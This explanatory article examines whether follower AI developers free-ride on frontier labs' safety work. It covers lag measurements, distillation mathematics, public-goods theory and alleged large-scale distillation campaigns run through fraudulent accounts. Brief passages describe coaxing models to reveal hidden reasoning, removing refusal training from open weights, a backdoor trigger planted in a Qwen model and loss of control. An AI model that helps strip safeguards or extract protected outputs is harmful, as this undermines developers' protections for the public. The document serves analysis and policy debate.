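# Free-riding by follower AI developers on frontier labs' safety research and safeguards

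## Frontier labs, their followers and the safeguards at issue

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 there are only a handful. They also fund much of the work meant to keep such models from causing harm: research into how models misbehave, tests for dangerous skills, training models to decline harmful requests, and monitoring users. Other developers reach the same capability some months later, often with far less computing power, and some then give the model away to anyone who wants it. Companies and governments disagree about whether these developers owe anything for the earlier safety work, and whether their releases undo it.

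A *leader* is a developer whose models are at or near the highest capability available at the time. A *follower* is a developer that reaches a given capability after a leader has shown it, and the *lag* is the number of months between the two. Both labels are specific to a capability and a date, so a company can lead in one capability and follow in another, and its position can change within a year.

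### Who leads and who follows

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on it with 65 points, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored higher than the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the start-up Moonshot AI, which had 47.

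Besides Moonshot, the Chinese followers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM series. Most of them usually publish their best models as *open-weight* models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Alibaba, however, keeps its larger Qwen 4 closed, so customers can use it only through an interface to Alibaba's own computers.

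Followers also include American and European companies. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, and Thinking Machines Lab has a small model called Inkling 2 Mini. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection have released open models for companies to run on their own servers. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* presented these as an American response to a year of Chinese dominance in open weights. Mistral AI is a French follower. Meta is also a follower, but its weights are closed. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155.3 two months earlier.

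Leading labs also publish open-weight models, usually weaker than their best ones. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

### How long the lag is

Most measurements of the lag concern open-weight models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. To test significance, Epoch recomputed the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recomputations, a threshold that is generous to the follower. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

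Kimi K2.5 shows how much the estimated lag depends on whether small score differences count. It scored 148.2 in January 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August. A strict count puts Kimi K2.5 nearly six months behind at the least. A generous count can treat the gap of under two points as noise and measure the lag from the first later model that was clearly better than Kimi K2.5.

Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable models. Epoch earlier estimated a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

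The newest count is by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score, and counts the days since. The scores come from a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, so release-day figures understate how far behind followers are the rest of the time. Raschka's release-day figures are 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo,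 and they show no clear trend.

His rule is about as strict as the stricter of Epoch's rules, yet it gives half the lag for the leading open model. The difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks, or from the measurement happening to fall a month after a strong release.

A general index is also a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months. The lower number comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on them as closed models from February. The higher number comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack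 from start to finish without help. One of these is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so on its tests the followers had been catching up. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably understates them slightly. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and the July result does not show that any open model will soon repeat them.

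In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This may mean the gap has widened again since July, or only that Epoch and AISI use different tests.

Kimi K3 shows that a general estimate of a model's lag may not hold for hacking. By Raschka's count, it was only 95 days behind when its weights were released. But it did much worse than the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking ability that same July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by the US standards agency, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that its overall score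 was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

Three to seven months is a fair working range for how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, with cyber capabilities towards the upper end. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware gives for Chinese models is a projection of what tighter export controls and stronger defences against copying might do, and Raschka's December figures do not show it yet. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer, matching the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

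AISI describes the lag as preparation time, the months in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

### How a follower catches up

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that computing power alone should leave Chinese developers about 13 months behind, and it puts their actual lag at six and a half months. The way developers build a language model helps explain what could make up the difference.

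Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it useful, first by training it on example prompts with good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs the model's code to see if it works, or a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers also do most of their safety training during post-training.

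Followers copy mostly in post-training, because they can get the data for it from a leader's model. Post-training data consist largely of prompts with good answers and worked solutions, which the model will produce for anyone with an account. Nobody can extract the trillions of tokens of text needed for pretraining from a rival's service, so a follower has to collect its own text and pay for its own computing. DeepSeek still needed substantial computing to train V4-Pro, though less than OpenAI appears to have used for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and GPT-5 about seven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

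A leader's results can reach a follower's model through three channels. The first is *imitation of a demonstrated result*. When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training recipe. But the release showed that training a model to reason at length before answering worked, so competitors knew where to direct their effort. DeepSeek-R1 followed 130 days later, by Raschka's count. A leader can restrict access to its models or keep its methods secret, but it can hardly sell a product while concealing that the product works. The second channel is *published research*, which leaders can use too. DeepSeek, for example, openly described its method for R1. The third is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model.

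### Distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name and its usual form in 2015. They wanted to compress a large network into a small one, and they owned both. Their teacher does not just pick a next token. It gives every candidate token i a raw score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher τ flattens them. The student computes its own probabilities pᵢ in the same way, and training reduces the loss

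L = α τ² Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − (1 − α) log p(y)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they move apart. The last term, which uses the student's probabilities at τ = 1, is the ordinary penalty for giving a low probability to the correct token y. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The factor τ² compensates for a high temperature shrinking the first term's training signal by roughly that factor.

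A teacher model completing "The capital of Australia is" might assign 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney, 2% to Melbourne and 1% to Perth. These probabilities show that Sydney is a far more natural mistake than Perth, which the answer "Canberra" alone does not. At a temperature of τ = 2, Canberra falls to 65% and Sydney rises to 18%, so the student gets a stronger signal from the plausible wrong answers.

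An outsider normally sees none of these numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Adversarial Distillation*, draws the line here. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading American labs, so it has an interest in the matter.) A company that distils its own model, or a model under a permissive licence, may use the teacher's probabilities and even its internal activations. Someone who distils a closed model against its terms of use usually has only the text. The student then trains on the teacher's answers as if they were ordinary training examples. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

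L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the same loss as in pretraining, with the teacher's writing in place of the internet's. Its target is nearly the same as that of the original form. If the teacher samples its answers at temperature 1, the average of this loss over many answers equals the divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that training cannot change. The outsider's method is less efficient, because it would need about a hundred answers to see "Sydney" seven times, while the owner can read the 7% directly.

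The Forum says the result of copying depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. Leaders who suspect copying therefore look for very large numbers of queries, such as those Anthropic says Alibaba sent to its Claude models. Leaders also commonly hide the full chain of reasoning behind an answer. Collecting more outputs doesn't recover the hidden reasoning, so copiers try to coax the model into revealing it.

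### Two places to put a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm from a model. *Model-level* safeguards are part of the model's weights. The standard example is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model during post-training for declining harmful requests, such as help with an attack on a hospital's network. *System-level* safeguards operate outside the model. They include classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts and answers as they pass and block the dangerous ones, as well as account monitoring and customer identity checks.

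A model trained on a frontier model's answers may learn some of its refusals, if the follower leaves them in the training data, but it cannot acquire the frontier lab's classifiers, which are separate programs running on the lab's computers. A follower that keeps its model closed can pay to build its own classifiers and monitoring. A follower that publishes its weights has fewer options. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on control over access, which the developer permanently loses once copies are in circulation, and that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

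The Forum complains that copying can transfer dangerous abilities without the safety measures. Economists define free-riding as benefiting from a good that others pay for while contributing less than a fair share. The charge against the followers therefore depends on whether they gain the capability without paying for the safeguards.

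## What free-riding means here

Free-riding is a term from the economics of public goods. *The Economist as Social Physician* (Hammond) traces the modern theory to a paper Paul Samuelson published in 1954. Samuelson distinguished goods that one person uses up, such as bread, from goods that many people can enjoy at once, such as national defence. An army that protects fifty million people can protect one more without protecting the others any less. Economists now call such goods *non-rival*. The textbook definition of a *public good* adds that it is *non-excludable*, meaning that nobody can practically keep out people who don't pay. That wording owes most to Richard Musgrave. *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the Crystallization of the Standard Rationale for Public Goods* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2017) traces his writings on the subject from 1937 to 1973.

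Everyone uses the same unit of a non-rival good, so Samuelson added up what it is worth to each person and compared the total with the cost. Those values are hard to learn because a person who expects to enjoy the good anyway can understate how much he values it and let others pay.

Few goods fit the definition perfectly. Critics pointed out to Samuelson that most of what governments provide, such as roads and hospitals, gets worse as more people use it. He agreed, and called his model an extreme case. AI safety also mixes public goods with other kinds. A published method for detecting when a model is lying is a public good, since any lab can use it and no lab can stop another from using it. If the lab that found the method keeps it secret, the method is still non-rival but has become excludable, which economists call a *club good*. The classifiers a leading lab runs on its own model belong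 to that lab alone, but if they prevent a cyberattack, everyone it might have harmed benefits, including the lab's competitors.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may provide too little safety, because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefit.

### Why companies underinvest in ideas

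Safety research produces information, which is hard to sell for reasons Arrow (1962) gave in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Information can be expensive to discover but costs almost nothing to reproduce, so the first customer can become a competitor. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because using an idea in a product reveals some of it, as happened with OpenAI's o1.

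Patents help a little. Arrow imagined an inventor who finds, after elaborate tests, that a metal withstands high heat. A patent might let him charge people who use that metal. But a second inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and so is everyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. No workable patent law could charge all of them.

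Arrow expected private companies to do too little research because it is risky, because they capture only part of its value, and because one discovery can serve any amount of production. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is useful only as an input to more research. Much safety research is of this kind. It is also harder to profit from than the heat-resistant metal in Arrow's example, because many of the people it protects are not customers of any AI company.

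Arrow also argued that once a discovery exists, it is best for society if everybody uses it, free of charge apart from the cost of passing it on. A company that successfully charges for its discovery causes people to use it too little. Arrow was worried about the research that nobody did, and he thought governments or other non-profit funders would have to pay for it.

### Four labs and one safety result

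Suppose any of four labs could do a piece of safety research that costs 5, and the result would be worth 3 to each of them. A lab that pays for it alone spends 5 to get 3, and loses 2. A lab that waits loses nothing, and gains 3 if another lab pays. So no lab pays, even though the result would have been worth 12 in total, a net gain of 7 for the group.

Nobody in this example is free-riding. Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two forms of the problem. In one, the incentive not to contribute stops people from producing the good at all, so nobody can free-ride on it. In the other, some people produce the good and free riders enjoy it without contributing.

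The labs could avoid this outcome by sharing the cost. If all four split it, each pays 1.25 and comes out 1.75 ahead. If only two split it, each pays 2.5 and gains 0.5, but the other two gain 3 each, so every lab would rather be outside the pair. David Hume observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for a way to leave the work to the rest. Four labs are closer to the two neighbours, and the failure in the example depends on each lab deciding alone. An agreement would be harder with dozens of followers in several countries.

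Now suppose one lab values the result at 6, perhaps because it has the most capable model and will face the problem first. It pays the 5 and gains 1. The other three pay nothing and gain 3 each, so they are now free riders in the strict sense. In his 1965 book on free-riding, Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged" because one member values the good enough to provide it alone.

There are two objections to this free-riding, even though all four labs are better off than with no result and the cost would have been 5 however many labs used it. Cullity says the usual objection to harmless free-riding is that it is unfair, because free riders allow themselves a privilege that they rely on others not to take. The economic objection is that free-riding can prevent the next result from being produced. Suppose that result costs 8 and is again worth 6 to one lab and 3 to each of the others.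 Its total value is 15, but no single lab values it at more than 6, so no lab produces it.

The example also assumes that a rival's gain doesn't hurt the lab that paid. If the three free riders use the result to win customers from the paying lab, that lab's gain falls below 6, and it may not pay even for the first result.

### Goods that add up, best-shot goods and weakest-link goods

The four-lab example has a single result that somebody either pays for or doesn't. Usually each party can contribute more or less, and then it matters how the contributions combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is what party i contributes and X is the amount that everybody gets, the three rules are:

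- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so only the largest contribution counts
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defence of a city to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine to protect a group. If the city has one wall and all the builders' work adds to its strength, safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can come over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link, the builder who does the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot, the builder who does the most.

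Varian was writing about computer security, and his model carries over to AI labs fairly well. Party i values a safe outcome at vᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, and so receives

vᵢ P(X) − cᵢxᵢ

where P(X) is the probability that nothing goes wrong. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so the others cut back to match the party with the lowest ratio.

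For example, suppose effort costs 1 per unit for everyone and P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), so each further unit of effort helps less than the one before. A party acting alone keeps adding effort until v·e^(−x) = 1, which gives a probability of safety of 1 − 1/v. A leader that values safety at 20 would choose 95%, while a follower that values it at 2 would choose 50%.

| Rule and values | Each chooses alone | Best for the two together |
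|---|---|---|
| Best-shot, 20 and 20 | 95% | 97.5% |
| Best-shot, 20 and 2 | 95% | 95.5% |
| Weakest-link, 20 and 20 | 95% | 95% |
| Weakest-link, 20 and 2 | 50% | 91% |

(Lower levels are also stable under the weakest-link rule, because nobody gains by moving up alone. The table follows Varian in taking the highest stable level as the likely one.)

Hirshleifer concluded that best-shot goods suffer more from underprovision than ordinary public goods do, and weakest-link goods less. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this and found that subjects free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. The rows with equal values show why free-riding is less common under the weakest-link rule. A party that falls short lowers the level for itself as well, so it can't leave the job to others.

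But this is only reassuring if the parties care about the outcome about equally. When one of them cares much less, the weakest-link rule gives by far the worst result in the table, 50% when 91% would have been best. Leaders and followers may well differ in this way. A company that expects regulators to blame it for an attack has more reason to prevent one than a company that nobody can trace.

### Which kind of good AI safety is

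Safety knowledge is close to a best-shot good. If one lab works out how to detect a hidden goal in a model and publishes the method, the other labs have it too, and a second lab that finds the same method independently adds little. This holds only if results carry over from one developer's models to another's. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a trigger in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, so that it misbehaved on cue. They then found a steering vector (a direction that, added to the model's internal activations, changes its behaviour) that almost stopped the misbehaviour. When they translated the vector into the internal terms of two larger models, one of them a Llama model with a different architecture, it cut misbehaviour from about 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. The experiment shows that safety methods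 can transfer between developers' models, but it is weak evidence about transfer to frontier models, because the larger of the two had only three billion parameters. The paper, which came from the company Martian, also argues for a law that would depend on such transfer.

Safety knowledge doesn't fit the best-shot rule exactly, because contributions partly add up. Research builds on earlier research and, as Arrow noted, it helps to have several groups trying different approaches early in a field. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between, and safety knowledge is a better-shot good.

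Knowing how to protect a model protects nobody until a developer applies it, and protection against misuse is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose that a leader's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and that an equally capable follower blocks 10%. Of every 1,000 dangerous requests, the leader would answer 10 and the follower 900. If a share s of the requests goes to the follower, the number answered is

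10 + 890s

If a fifth of the 1,000 requests go to the follower, 188 get an answer, and if half do, 455 get one. If everyone with bad intentions goes straight to the follower, 900 get an answer and the leader's safeguards make no difference. People who try the leader first and then the follower do about as well, because one model or the other answers 901 of the 1,000 requests, provided that the two models' refusals are independent.

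The formula also shows that improving the follower's safeguards can do more good than improving the leader's. If the leader goes from stopping 99% of dangerous requests to 99.9%, it stops at most 9 more in every 1,000. If the follower goes from 10% to 50%, it stops up to 400 more. The follower's improvement stops more requests overall once more than about one dangerous request in 45 goes to the follower.

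### Where the weakest-link picture fails

That arithmetic assumes that people who want to misuse a model will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Some will, such as a criminal group planning to attack a company's network, which has good reason to compare models. But a person acting on impulse may type the question into whatever chatbot is already on their phone and give up after a refusal. Running a large open-weight model also takes some skill and equipment or rented computers, although other companies offer to run such models for a fee. If only a fifth of dangerous requests go to the follower, the leader's safeguards, which stop 99% of the requests they receive, still stop 792 of every 1,000 overall, so they are not wasted. Cornes's term "weaker-link" suits this situation better than Hirshleifer's because the lowest contribution matters most, but the others count.

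The example also assumed that the follower was equally capable, but followers usually trail, and Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. A follower that answers nine dangerous requests in ten does less harm if its answers don't work. When only the newest models can carry out an attack, only the safeguards of a few leaders matter. Those safeguards stop being enough once a follower's model can carry out the same attack and will comply when asked. Protection against a given kind of misuse therefore becomes a weakest-link good as followers reach the capability, and how long that takes depends on how far they lag.

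Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer can't stop. This can happen inside the lab, before any outsider has used the model. Unlike misuse, it doesn't depend on outsiders seeking out the least careful lab. Each lab has its own risk, and these risks roughly add up. If four labs each had an independent 2% chance of a serious loss of control in some year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If one lab removed its own risk entirely, the total would fall to 5.9%, even if the other three did nothing. A leader's care therefore matters more here than it does against misuse, and more still if the most capable models are also the most likely to escape control. Followers can still do damage, because a careful leader lowers the risk at other labs only by publishing methods that they then use.

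### Three complaints under one name

When people accuse followers of free-riding on frontier labs, they may have any of three things in mind.

Followers use safety research that leaders have published. This costs the lab that published it very little, since the paper is already written. A lab that publishes a way to make models safer presumably hopes that other labs will use it. Arrow's argument also implies that once a result exists, the more labs use it the better. The only real economic complaint is that the publishing lab gets no payment and so has less reason to do the next piece of research. If that is the problem, somebody should pay for more research, and discouraging followers from reading it would make matters worse.

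Followers also copy capabilities, which the leader does not want to share. The leader sells access to its model under terms that often forbid using the outputs to train a competitor. It is trying to run the model as a club good, and the copier gets around the exclusion. The copier may have paid the ordinary price for every answer it collected, but it has not paid a share of the cost of developing the model. The loss falls mainly on the leader, as lost sales, while the public may gain from cheaper models, at least in the short run. This copying is not a safety problem unless the copied capability is dangerous.

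Some followers also leave out safeguards. This mostly harms outsiders, such as a hospital whose network somebody attacks with the follower's model. Cullity distinguishes public goods that people produce by giving up resources from those they produce by holding back, as when factories limit their pollution. Safety research is the first kind, and refusing dangerous requests is the second. A developer that answers such requests saves the cost of safeguards and attracts customers who dislike refusals, while still benefiting from everyone else's restraint, which brings fewer disasters and a public and government that still tolerate AI companies. Vilfredo Pareto described this incentive in 1916. If everybody but one person refrains from something harmful, the community loses very little and that person gains a lot.

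The complaints can overlap. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance capabilities, so a published safety method may help a follower build a stronger model. But each complaint can also arise without the others, and a remedy for one may not fix the rest. Stopping a follower from copying, for example, does not make it add safeguards.

### Hard cases

Take a follower that distils a leader's model against its terms and then adds safeguards just as good as the leader's. It is enjoying a good that the leader paid for, the capability, and contributing nothing to the cost, so on that count it is a free rider. On safety it is not. It blocks the same 99% of dangerous requests, and a malicious user gains nothing by switching. The leader can still complain about lost sales, and perhaps that lost sales leave it less money for safety research, but it can't complain that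 the follower has made the world more dangerous. (This follower almost certainly keeps its model closed, since safeguards as good as the leader's would be unlikely to survive publication of the weights.)

It is harder to say whether a follower is free-riding if it copies nothing and adds no safeguards. Suppose it collects its own text, trains its own model and discovers its own methods, so it owes the leaders nothing for its capabilities, but it still answers 90% of dangerous requests. Complete independence is unlikely, because the leaders' products have at least shown the follower what is possible.

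Whether a follower's free-riding is unfair depends on whether one can owe something for a benefit one never asked for. Robert Nozick thought not. In an example of his that Cullity recounts, people throw books into your house and then demand payment. John Rawls limited the duty to contribute to people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of an arrangement or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers. On this view, the follower could say that it never asked the leaders to be careful. Nozick's critics reply with the example of a village threatened by tigers. The villagers need a fence, which will protect everyone or no one and is worth far more to each villager than the wood he would have to collect. They argue that a villager who refuses to help is behaving unfairly, even though he never asked for a fence. Protection against misuse looks more like the fence than the books, because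 a follower can't opt out of a world with fewer AI-assisted attacks.

This reply works only if the safeguards' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, though, and some followers would deny that they do. They may think that the dangers are mostly imaginary, or that the leaders' refusals block too many harmless questions. Cullity mentions a similar objection, that the fairness argument is weaker when people disagree about which benefits the group should produce. The charge of free-riding therefore assumes that a safeguard is necessary and can't establish that it is.

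"Free-riding" is probably too mild a word for what this follower does. A factory that poisons a river does wrong mainly because it harms the people downstream, whether or not other factories have installed filters. If the follower's model helps people attack hospitals, the hospitals have a complaint regardless of what other labs have spent. They would have it even if no developer had any safeguards, and by Cullity's distinction there would then be no free-riding.

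Finally, suppose that a leader trained its own model on books, articles and forum posts without paying the people who wrote them. The leader benefits from the writers' work and contributes nothing to their costs, so it is free-riding by the same definition that covers the distilling follower. In both cases, a developer has taken work that is easy to copy and used it to compete with the people who produced it. The leader's terms forbid training on its outputs, but that does not clearly separate the two cases, because publishing text for anyone to read is not obviously permission to build a substitute for it, and some of the writers may have forbidden that as well.

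A leader that trained its models on other people's text has a weaker claim against followers that copy its capabilities, whether or not the charge of hypocrisy is a good argument about distillation rules. Its complaint about followers' missing safeguards is no weaker, because the people those safeguards would protect did not train models on anyone's text.

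## How followers copy capabilities, and how much they gain

The complaint about copied capabilities rests on the assumption that copying gives a follower much of a leader's ability for far less than the leader paid. Leaders have published mostly counts of the answers that followers collected, which don't show how much those answers improved anyone's model.

### The alleged campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax mainly wanted examples of *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps with tools such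 as a code editor. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude could act as the scorer in reinforcement learning.

The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Much of the new data was for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training where a model learns from example prompts with good answers.

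| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What the company used Claude for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Worked reasoning on software and agentic tasks, as fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Worked reasoning for training its Kimi models |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Worked reasoning from Claude Opus for training |
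| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaning up reasoning it had already collected, grading answers, writing training tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, judging answers |

The five counts add up to about 190 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

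There are probably far fewer training examples than exchanges, since one agentic task can take dozens of exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its model-training software, which is closer to hiring a programmer than to copying a model.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, converted the February counts into tokens in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he got 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion. Lambert thought that Moonshot and MiniMax's total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens,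 or 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's data. That is far more than fine-tuning seems to need, so Alibaba may never have trained on much of it.

### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls that would slow them down. The Washington think tank SCSP shares its concern about copying, but SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. According to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, OpenAI has also named Chinese companies, and Google has reported similar activity without naming any. OpenAI and Google are also rivals of the accused companies. Still, if there was no large-scale copying, three companies with separate records are all wrong.

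Adding up the disclosures would count some exchanges twice because the periods they cover overlap. Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba, given by SCSP, is 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, and its later figure is 151 million for May to July. Either Alibaba sped up sharply over the summer or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a stronger claim in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek distilled.

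The agencies give some details that can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But three of the twelve came out after that period, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek also released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve were available. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both that DeepSeek released during 2025.

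The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so Moonshot would have had about five weeks to collect the data and train on it. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* says that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 for this reason. Anthropic's September report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. These are reasons to give little weight to the agencies' account of which models were trained on which models' outputs, though they don't rule out copying by Moonshot or DeepSeek.

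The best evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for training smaller Qwen models. These documents are much harder to dismiss than a rival's count of suspicious accounts, but the examples are small and don't show that any company built its flagship model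 this way.

China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. The denial is hard to reconcile with the papers Reuters found. Chinese officials took a more defensible position at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

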